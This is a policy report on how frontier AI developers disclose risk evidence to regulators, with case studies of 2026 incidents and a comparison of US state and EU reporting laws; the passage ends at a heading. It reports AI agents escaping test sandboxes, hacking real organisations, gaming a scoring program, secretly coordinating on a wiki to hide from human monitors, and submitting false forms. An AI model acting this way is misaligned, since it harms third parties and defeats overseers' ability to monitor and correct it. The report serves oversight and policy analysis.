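# Whether frontier AI developers can safely disclose evidence of risks to regulators

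## What developers know and what they risk by sharing it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They test these models, use them internally and see them go wrong, usually before anyone outside the company has examined them. Risk evidence, meaning anything a developer knows that bears on danger from its models, therefore starts out inside these companies. Governments need this evidence to decide what rules to write and when to intervene. But it may also show that the company did something wrong, and the authority that receives it may have the power to punish the company.

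The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Both companies disclosed in the summer that their AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. They had told the Commission before they told the public, according to an official quoted in July in Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission says it has only asked questions so far and is still assessing the replies. An investigation is not a sanction, and it's unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape during testing, a doubt central to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Still, any other developer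 with an undisclosed bad test result has reason to watch what happens next.

### Why regulators depend on developers

Companies run their most capable models internally first. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and later models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7) were also used in-house before release, as documented in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). Some future models may never be released. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear view on what AI companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and a fifth expected public release. The sample is small, but these researchers are close to the work.

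Regulators can learn about a publicly sold model from user complaints, academic research and journalism, but they have no such sources for a model that only employees use. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that regulators therefore cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. The internal versions can also be more dangerous than the public ones. Staff may work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and may let them change code or start training runs. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of information with nuclear power, where US inspectors sit on site with live access to monitoring data, and with medicines, where companies file trial protocols and results with the regulator before and during testing. They add that an AI regulator often has to know that a company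 has a powerful internal model before it can demand the documents that would have revealed the model's existence.

Developers or their contractors also carry out the risk evaluations of some prominent models, according to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor commissioned. Bommasani and colleagues worry about the precedent set by energy companies, which understood the climate effects of their products but did not fully share what they knew with policymakers.

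Developers sometimes give outsiders access to their internal models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable ones for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. A regulator would want to know that, but people outside the companies know it only because the four developers agreed to take part.

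The EU has gone furthest in giving a regulator powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand information, evaluate a model directly and request access to source code. In June 2026 it had 140 staff, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that another 38 people were due to join. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). An office of that size can check some of the answers in depth but will have to take many others on trust.

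Employees are another possible source, and the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for them (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). But whistleblowers have to notice the problem, recognize that it matters to a regulator and then risk their careers, so Kwon and Casper don't expect this channel to fill the gap.

### The kinds of risk evidence

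An example of an incident is an AI agent in a security test reaching the internet and breaking into another company's servers. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the same agent might find a working password for those servers, but an engineer stops the run before the agent uses it.

A capability test result shows what a model could do, whether or not it has ever done it. For example, a test might show that a model can find an unknown flaw in widely used software and write a working attack. An assessment of internal use is the company's judgement of what could go wrong with the models that its own staff and systems rely on. For example, the company might write in a memo that AI agents now change the code for training its next model, and that a tenth of those changes get no review from a human expert.

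These four differ in how likely outsiders are to find out if the company says nothing. A serious incident usually has a victim, who may notice and complain, but the other three do not. If a company doesn't report a near miss, quite possibly nobody outside will ever hear of it, so even a modest fear of punishment could be enough to keep the company silent.

A worrying test result need not involve any violation, but it does show that the company knew about the risk. If the company releases the model and somebody gets hurt, a claimant's lawyer will want the document as evidence of that knowledge.

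The fullest proposal for the last category comes from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*. They look at models that do work which shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure, and they sort what a company should disclose under four headings:

- Capabilities, such as how far the internal models outperform the public ones in areas like hacking.
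- Usage, such as how long agents work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews.
- Safety mitigations, such as whether the company has tried to get a model to fool its monitors.
- Governance, such as which internal uses the company forbids and who has access.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a developer report whenever its internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The public would get a summary, and regulators or trusted evaluators would get the sensitive detail. They concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these reports and that a company could understate its risks. But they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published safety frameworks leave a written record that can embarrass them later. That seems optimistic to the extent that the record consists of the company's own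 statements.

### What a company may fear

A regulator can waive only the consequences it controls, and those are less than half of what a company has to worry about when it discloses evidence of risks.

| Consequence | Who brings it about | Can the regulator that receives the report waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | That regulator, or another authority | Its own, yes; another authority's, no |
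| Fine | That regulator, or another authority | Yes, within its own powers |
| Blocked release | A regulator with power over the market | Yes, but a dangerous model may then stay in use |
| Prosecution | A public prosecutor | Usually not, unless the prosecutor agrees |
| Private lawsuit | Injured people, customers, shareholders | No; that takes legislation |
| Bad publicity | Press, customers, investors | No; it can only keep the report confidential |
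| Loss of secrets to rivals | Whoever leaks or obtains the report | No; it can only guard the report well |

Unlike a fine, a blocked release or a prosecution, an investigation is not a sanction, but it can still harm a company. It takes up the time of senior staff, whom the Commission may interview, and it can oblige the company to hand over far more than it first reported.

The regulator that receives a report may also share it with others. Kwon and Casper note that under California's law, for example, the state's emergency services office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies. An informal understanding with the regulator gives a developer little protection if it doesn't bind the other recipients.

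Charnock and colleagues considered these fears under each of their four headings. Figures on computing power could reveal a developer's research strategy to a rival or spur that rival to speed up. Details of safeguards could help an attacker get round them. For both problems, they propose keeping the sensitive parts out of public documents. This is a reasonable way to protect secrets, but it doesn't solve the problem of a bad finding. They acknowledge that a private report limits the damage to a company's reputation but cannot stop the regulator from judging its practices inadequate. They argue that developers still benefit from finding a weakness before it leads to an accident or an enforcement case. That is true, but a company gets most of that benefit by looking for the weakness and fixing it. Reporting it helps the company mainly when outside experts spot something its own staff missed.

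Some evidence from cybersecurity suggests that legal fear keeps findings hidden. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, reports that after cyberattacks, insurers and policyholders often turn to lawyers before engineers, and firms conceal forensic findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. It predicts the same with AI. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) likewise thought that developers without legal protection may have strong reasons to suppress what they know. This is expert opinion, not a measured result, but it is consistent with developers' incentives.

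### The protections on offer

When people speak of "protecting" companies that report, they may mean any of at least five rules, which protect against different consequences.

Confidentiality limits publicity and protects trade secrets by keeping a report from the public, competitors or litigants, but the regulator can still use the report to fine the company. A use restriction goes further by preventing the report from being used as evidence against the company that made it. The regulator can still bring a case if it can prove the same facts from other sources, such as server logs or a victim's testimony, unless the restriction also covers evidence that the regulator found through the report.

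A reduced penalty lowers the fine for a company that meets stated conditions, typically prompt reporting and repair. Immunity removes the penalty altogether. Neither stops private lawsuits unless the statute covers them too. Enforcement discretion, the regulator's freedom not to pursue a case it could bring, is the weakest of the five because companies can't hold the regulator to it. A regulator may be lenient for years, then become stricter under a new head or under political pressure after an accident.

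A safe harbor is a rule that grants reduced penalties or immunity on conditions fixed in advance. The version in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is typical. A company qualifies if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it, but the rule excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases. Bommasani and colleagues also call for a safe harbor, but theirs gives the developer no protection and is for independent researchers who test a company's models and fear that the company will ban or sue them.

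### The 2024 proposal for responsible reporting

Much of this debate goes back to *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, by Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024). Several of them worked at Google DeepMind at the time, so they knew a developer's worries first-hand. They started from a gap in public collections of AI failures, which covered harms that had already happened but left out near misses and anticipated risks. The largest collection had more than 2,000 reports.

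One proposal would have developers report to governments, to one another and to independent experts. Only governments would see commercially sensitive details about how a company builds and deploys its models. Evidence about risks and safeguards would go to all three groups, and a developer would receive other companies' reports only if it contributed its own.

Kolt and colleagues expected four things to discourage developers from sharing evidence of risks: loss of trade secrets, damage to reputation, legal liability, and the suspicion that rivals would not share theirs and would gain an advantage. They added that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some companies from testing rigorously, in which case the evidence would never be produced.

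For a voluntary scheme, they suggested anonymous reports and a bond-like upfront payment that developers would get back gradually as they took part in good faith. Anonymity would mostly hide a company's name from competitors and outside experts. A government with good security would still learn it, so anonymity would do little to ease the fear of fines. To address that fear, they proposed legislation with liability safe harbors modeled on environmental and financial regulation, and sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. The safe harbors, described in only a couple of sentences, would shield companies from liability "arising from participation in the reporting framework". A company's lawyers would want to know whether that covers the failure being reported or only the act of reporting it, and the wording leaves this unclear.

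Binding laws have followed. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. California enacted a frontier AI law in September 2025, New York enacted one that December, and Illinois also has one. All of these laws require developers to report certain serious events, and the EU's AI Office can fine a company that gives it incomplete or misleading information. Where these laws apply, a developer that fears the consequences of reporting must now weigh those consequences against the penalty for not reporting.

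## What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each had to decide what to disclose, and to whom, after their AI agents interfered with other people's computer systems. In most of the five public cases, the agents were taking a test, often of hacking skill and without the usual safeguards, and ended up acting on real targets.

| Case | Who noticed first | When the company knew | Whom it told before the public | How the public learned | Missing from the first account |
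|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July, after related warnings since May | Hugging Face; European Commission | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July | The earlier warnings; accounts used on other services |
| OpenAI agents post to a German wiki, May–July | The wiki's moderators, in June | Weeks before September, according to Reuters; OpenAI gives no date | Possibly the Commission, which won't give a date | Reuters, early September | When OpenAI knew and what it did |
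| Claude models break into four organisations, from January | Anthropic | 24 July for three, August for the fourth | The affected organisations; the testing partner; the Commission (for the first three) | Anthropic, 30 July and 9 September | The fourth break-in; signs that the models had ignored evidence |
| A Claude model affects real people during a UK government test | UK AI Security Institute | No public date | No public record | The Institute, 4 August | Anthropic's own analysis, which came on 23 October |
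| Claude models submit forms on government sites, May–August | Anthropic | Late September | Philadelphia police, State Department, White House | Anthropic and a State Department official, 9 October | Names of the agencies; number of visa applications |

### OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI (2026) wrote that its own models had done it, during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models had escaped a closed test environment and searched for material that would help them cheat.

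OpenAI added in the same post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is accurate, but it makes OpenAI look better than the full timeline does. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 19 July, a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own research systems set off the alarm that led OpenAI to discover the earlier activity. Two days before that alarm, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

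OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the agents to Hugging Face's breach on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind, asked about them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI went public the next day, which is fast, but Hugging Face already had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. A European Commission official said in July that the Commission had heard before the public did, which can't have meant much more than a day's notice.

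OpenAI had also had warnings well before the breach:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board on an internal server, and saw cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security alarm led responders to the hacking test. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- On 5 July, after the server had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet a day later.

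Nobody at OpenAI knew of the Hugging Face breach until 20 July, so nobody there could have reported it before then. But they could have reported these earlier events, which are the sort of near miss that a regulator would want to hear about. The only outsider that OpenAI mentions telling at the time is the maker of the server software, which received details of the flaw on 6 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet realize that the agents were communicating with one another, or that it mattered, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain the apparent failure to tell a regulator. The company concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

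The facts came out gradually after 21 July. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted the victim's 23-page account with OpenAI's short update of 28 July. In that update, OpenAI added that the unnamed "pre-release" model in its first post was a research prototype it never meant to release, and that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services, plus a few more during other tests. On 5 August, OpenAI staff showed some of the agents' messages at Black Hat, a security conference.

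The August report finally disclosed the scale of the attack. Agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that the report still omitted the prompt OpenAI's researchers had given the agents and the messages shown at Black Hat. OpenAI also withheld the name of one of the other services. The explanation for the attack changed too. METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the episode at OpenAI's request, concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how to fool the scoring program.

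### The German wiki

OpenAI also wrote in its 28 July update that it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach. It may have known by then of another case, which involved a great many agents but no similar break-in.

For about two months, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a mostly inactive German-language programming wiki, as a message board. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) put the number of edits at more than 15,000. The agents swapped tips on cheating in tests, hacking and hiding their behavior from human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, pieced the story together with the help of the account names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. OpenAI confirmed the case only after Reuters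 reported it in early September.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows for certain when it found out. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the posting stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site, which suggests that somebody at the company saw the problem and shut it down. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, but the employees had complained about executives, so the denial does not address most of the allegation. OpenAI did not say what it had known or when.

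OpenAI said it had handled the two cases differently because the Hugging Face incident was a security breach with an outside victim, so it followed an ordinary security playbook, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. It had classed the wiki as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, and considered it similar to examples it had already published. The company argued that neither it nor the field had a clear standard for reporting such cases. The Next Web thought this partly fair. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with reporting deadlines for serious breaches and serious harm, but a dormant wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

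OpenAI did, however, file an incident report about the wiki with the European Commission. The Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received the report but would not say when it arrived. If it arrived in July or August, OpenAI was willing to tell a regulator in confidence what it would not tell the public, which is roughly how a confidential reporting system is meant to work. If it arrived after the Reuters story, public exposure probably did more to prompt it than any duty or protection.

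Members of the US Congress had less success getting information. Pat Ryan, a Democratic representative, said that he and a colleague wrote to OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach to ask whether it knew of any similar cases, and that the company refused to answer.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's announcement of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened to its own models. Anthropic found that something similar had, and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

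The search began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude, Anthropic's family of models, had broken into the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment supplied by an outside firm, Irregular, had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude obtained credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

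Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, and published on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing, so Anthropic could have fixed the configuration and stayed quiet, with a fair chance that nobody would ever have found out. This makes the case more informative than OpenAI's breach. It shows that a developer will sometimes volunteer evidence that outsiders don't have, even without a safe harbor.

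Anthropic disclosed its incidents under favorable circumstances, though. OpenAI had gone first and received the worst of the publicity. Anthropic closed its post by listing ways its own incidents compared well with OpenAI's: it had found them through a proactive review, the models had used access that was already open instead of breaking out, and the cause was closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A developer with more damaging incidents would have had less to gain from disclosing them.

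On 9 September, Anthropic published a longer analysis that superseded parts of that list. It disclosed a fourth break-in, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January, which the first search had missed. Staff found the relevant transcripts in August while assembling material for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automatic filter had flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

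Anthropic also withdrew much of its July explanation. It had written that the models attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. It now judged that they had leaned towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it, and called their behavior reckless. When researchers reran the transcript of one model, Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had been somewhat reassured that another model stopped its attack on realizing that the target was real. Reruns suggested that this had been luck, since the model usually kept going. In its September post, Anthropic also mentioned that one model had deleted a victim's records, which the July account had left out.

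Anthropic blamed its earlier overconfidence on its wish to disclose quickly. That explanation seems right, and it points to a problem for any rule with a short deadline. A company that reports within days will get some things wrong, and it will be reluctant to report at all if the authority may later treat those errors as misleading statements.

### A government test and a false police tip

In the next Anthropic case, the UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its normal practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute published this on 4 August, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October. Because the government ran the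 test, it did not need a developer to volunteer this evidence.

Anthropic's last disclosure involved much milder behavior and drew a sharp response from Washington. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers four kinds of behavior:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
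- getting at data that sat behind a fee or an access token;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits on a web tool.

Anthropic rated all of this as significantly less severe than the break-ins, with minimal effect on the world. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the agencies publicly, partly because the organisations involved asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

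*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) quoted a State Department official as saying that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 applications for non-immigrant visas through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them, and the model had not hacked anything. Anthropic told the department on 8 October about incidents it had discovered in late September, and contacted the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force on AI, the next day. A developer that leaves a name out of its own report evidently can't count on the recipient to withhold it.

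The police case followed a similar timetable. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and claimed to have information. ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, and that they then found the tip among the site's spam. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Most of those 81 days passed before Anthropic knew about the tip, but the police criticised the slow detection and the slow reporting together.

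Bot Mutiny reported that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring detects such behavior. Neither the visa applications nor the tip did much damage, and both could easily have stayed buried in a database.

### Standing rules for disclosure

By autumn, both companies were trying to replace improvised announcements with routine disclosure. In September, Anthropic promised to regularly publish what it learns about model behavior, with set criteria for what it reports and when. The October report was part of that effort.

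OpenAI published its misalignment reporting framework on 16 September. After the wiki story, it had promised a framework covering behavior that surfaces in training, in evaluation and after release. The framework sets targets of six and twelve business days for handling a case. ABC News noted that six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behavior also appeared that month.

A reporting framework depends on what happens inside the company first, and OpenAI had set out its plans for that in August. It works roughly as follows:

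1. An employee or an automated monitor notices behavior that may be misaligned. Examples are an agent that tries to get past a boundary, agents that coordinate without permission, and agents that get round another company's security.
2. OpenAI grades the behavior by severity. The grade determines whether staff must escalate the case and what response it requires.
3. The company brings in the security, safety and other teams that the plan assigns to such a case.
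4. Designated people decide whether to pause the activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and, later, allow work to resume.

All of these decisions rest with OpenAI. Its Safety Advisory Group of senior staff advises the leadership, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety practices. The plan provides for notifying affected parties "where appropriate" but doesn't mention regulators. Separately, incident reports under the EU code go to the AI Office and national authorities but aren't published. OpenAI said in September that it was also working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, but didn't name them.

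If a twelve-day clock had started when the internal team saw agents on the message board in late May, it would have run out by the middle of June, about a month before the break-in at Hugging Face. But somebody has to start the clock, and in May and June the people who saw the signs either did not grasp their importance or did not pass them on to people who would have. The new severity grades are meant to fix this, but they will help only with behavior that OpenAI has thought to list.

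The framework is also voluntary, so OpenAI can change its targets or miss them with no consequence except embarrassment. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that expanding the law was the better remedy.

### Why the evidence stayed inside

These cases only partly fit the assumption, made in much of the debate about safe harbors, that developers know about dangers and keep quiet for fear of the consequences. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months and the first visa application for about four. Once Anthropic knew about an incident, it usually told the public within days or a few weeks. Protection from penalties can't get a company to report something it hasn't noticed, although fear of liability might discourage it from looking, as Kolt and colleagues warned.

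The wiki is the one case where a developer seems to have known and said nothing publicly, and the reason is disputed. If OpenAI regarded the episode as one more research finding, a clearer definition of what to report would have helped, and a promise of leniency would have changed little. If executives pressed staff to keep quiet, they presumably feared something. It may have been regulators, but it could just as well have been more bad press during the Hugging Face affair, which a regulator can't prevent by promising leniency.

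These findings don't establish a rate of incidents. Anthropic's first search found six bad runs among 141,006, while the UK institute found nine among 43. However, the institute had deliberately connected the model to the internet, while most of Anthropic's tests ran offline. The counts also depend on how thorough the search was, as Anthropic's second search showed.

The cases include only companies that disclosed something or that outsiders exposed, so Google, Meta and xAI are absent. They may have had no such incidents, not searched their records as Anthropic did, or found something and not disclosed it. Anthropic itself had nothing to report on 20 July, although its logs already contained evidence of at least four break-ins.

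## What current laws require and promise

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two laws already required frontier developers to report certain events: California's SB 53, in force since January, and the EU's AI Act, which the AI Office could not enforce until August. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July, the Springfield Business Journal reported. SB 315 will not require developers to publish a safety framework or pay for an annual audit until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

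The three state laws share much of their wording. They apply to anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, whether or not the model is on sale. All of these developers have to report incidents, but only "large" ones, those with annual revenue above $500 million, can be fined under these laws for failing to report.

The EU sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A voluntary code of practice describes how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined and has to show that it complies in some other adequate way.

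The table compares the reporting rules in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* and the EU's act and code.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Critical safety incidents; summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
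| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after reasonable belief; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; in the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
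| Confidentiality | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share incident reports | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share reports | Exempt from public-records requests; officials may share incident reports | Confidentiality duties under Article 78 |
| Use restriction | None | None | None | None, though under the code a report is no admission of wrongdoing |
| Reduced penalty for self-reporting | None | None | None | None, though commitments under the code count when the Commission sets a fine |
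| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The 24-hour warnings go to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police.

An incident report to California can be short. It must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The EU's code requires much more. A first report must cover the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the evidence and the company's response, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The developer then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report includes an analysis of the root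 cause, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns such as data on near misses. Signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases for incidents they may have missed (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

This detail makes the EU's reports more useful for preventing future accidents. It also means that a developer has to give the body that can fine it a careful written account of how its own safeguards failed.

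### Confidentiality without immunity

All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but officials may still share the reports with one another. In California, the emergency office and the attorney general must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before doing so. New York's office may, but need not, consider those risks. It must consider sending reports to the state's attorney general, who brings cases under the act. In Illinois, the attorney general receives every incident report directly and has the sole power to sue for penalties, which go into one of the office's own funds.

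From January, a developer that reports the same incident in all three states will be reporting to an emergency planner, a financial regulator and a body that could sue it.

Summaries of internal-use assessments get somewhat stronger protection. California and Illinois restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and neither state lists them among the documents that officials may pass on. New York does allow its office to share them. The California rule is reassuring for a developer, but it may leave the evidence with officials who can't do much about it. Arnold and Llerena (2026) raise this objection in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, an analysis for the research group LawAI, because they think the federal government will often be the body that needs to act on such findings.

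None of the four regimes has a use restriction. The state acts don't prevent an attorney general from citing a company's own report in a case against it, and all three preserve rights and remedies under other laws. A hacked company can still sue the developer and ask a court to order production of the developer's copy of the report. The public-records exemption wouldn't block that request, because it covers only what the agency releases. New York and Illinois rule out private lawsuits over violations of the acts themselves, and only the attorney general can seek SB 53's penalties. But a victim of an AI agent would probably sue over the damage rather than over a late report.

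The EU's code comes closest to protecting developers. In its recitals, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that the report of a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This is useful but much weaker than a use restriction. If a developer reports that its agents stayed online for six days after the first alarm, the recital means it has not conceded that it broke the law, but the Commission can still use the six days as evidence of inadequate safeguards. The recital also records what the code's signatories recognize, so it is unlikely to bind a national prosecutor or an American court. According to act legal, the principle is comparable to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a notification doesn't automatically lead to a sanction, but it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

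The AI Act's own protection is confidentiality. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 55*, which contains the duty to report, the authorities have to treat everything they obtain, trade secrets included, according to the confidentiality rules of Article 78. The Commission then set out its procedure for fines in July, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Several of its provisions matter to a company that is deciding how much to hand over:

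- The Commission limits who can see confidential papers in its file, but those limits do not stop it from disclosing and using information that it needs to prove an infringement.
- Anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for a case agrees that the accused company may get access to them. If one developer volunteers papers that end up in a case against a rival, the rival's outside lawyers and experts may read them unredacted, though they may not show them to the rival or use them for anything else.
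- In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, on a first-look finding of an infringement. It can, for example, keep a model off the market.
- The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that clock, up to a total of ten years. A report that prompts such a request can therefore prolong the company's exposure.

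Neither the regulation nor the AI Act's rule on fines contains a discount for companies that come forward. *Article 101* requires the European Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, keep the fine proportionate, and take into account the commitments a company has made under a code of practice. A signatory that reported promptly could reasonably argue that it had kept one of those commitments and deserves credit. But the Commission would have to accept that argument, and the company can't know the size of the credit in advance. The code praises cooperation with the AI Office but doesn't attach any reduction to it.

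Signing the code may bring a smaller benefit earlier. Kodama and Chen quote Commission guidelines under which companies that don't sign may face more requests for information, because the AI Office knows less about how they comply.

### What a report can prove, and what silence costs

Under the state laws, an incident is not in itself a violation. A company can be fined under SB 53 for failing to file a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to follow its own published safety framework. Reporting an accident therefore doesn't admit a violation unless the accident happened because staff ignored the framework. If a company promised in its framework that engineers would shut down any test in which an agent reached the internet, and its report describes such a test continuing for another week, the attorney general could start to build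 a case.

Even then, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. California's legislators had considered a maximum of $10 million before they cut it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

A low maximum fine makes honest reporting less dangerous, but the same maximum applies to a company that hides an incident. A developer that expects a damaging lawsuit or a month of bad publicity could save a lot of money by staying silent, even if the state catches it and imposes the full fine. Its larger legal risks come from other sources, such as claims for damages or computer crime laws.

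In the EU, both risks are much larger. The Commission can fine a company with worldwide turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million for concealing a serious incident, since the act requires companies to report such incidents. It can also fine the company up to that amount for the failure that the report reveals, such as poor cybersecurity or a neglected risk assessment. A developer with a minor failure would usually do better to report it. If the failure is grave, the developer might see little difference between the fine for the failure and the fine for hiding it. Its decision would then depend mostly on whether it expects the Commission to find out.

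The laws are more lenient toward honest mistakes made in quick reporting, like those in Anthropic's July account. The three state laws let developers file amended reports and exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Under the EU's code, developers are expected to report what they know and note what is missing. However, Article 101 allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, even if the error was only negligent. That provision is in the clause on the Commission's formal requests, so it may not apply to a first incident report, but it would apply to answers to follow-up questions.

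### The Hugging Face breach under the state laws

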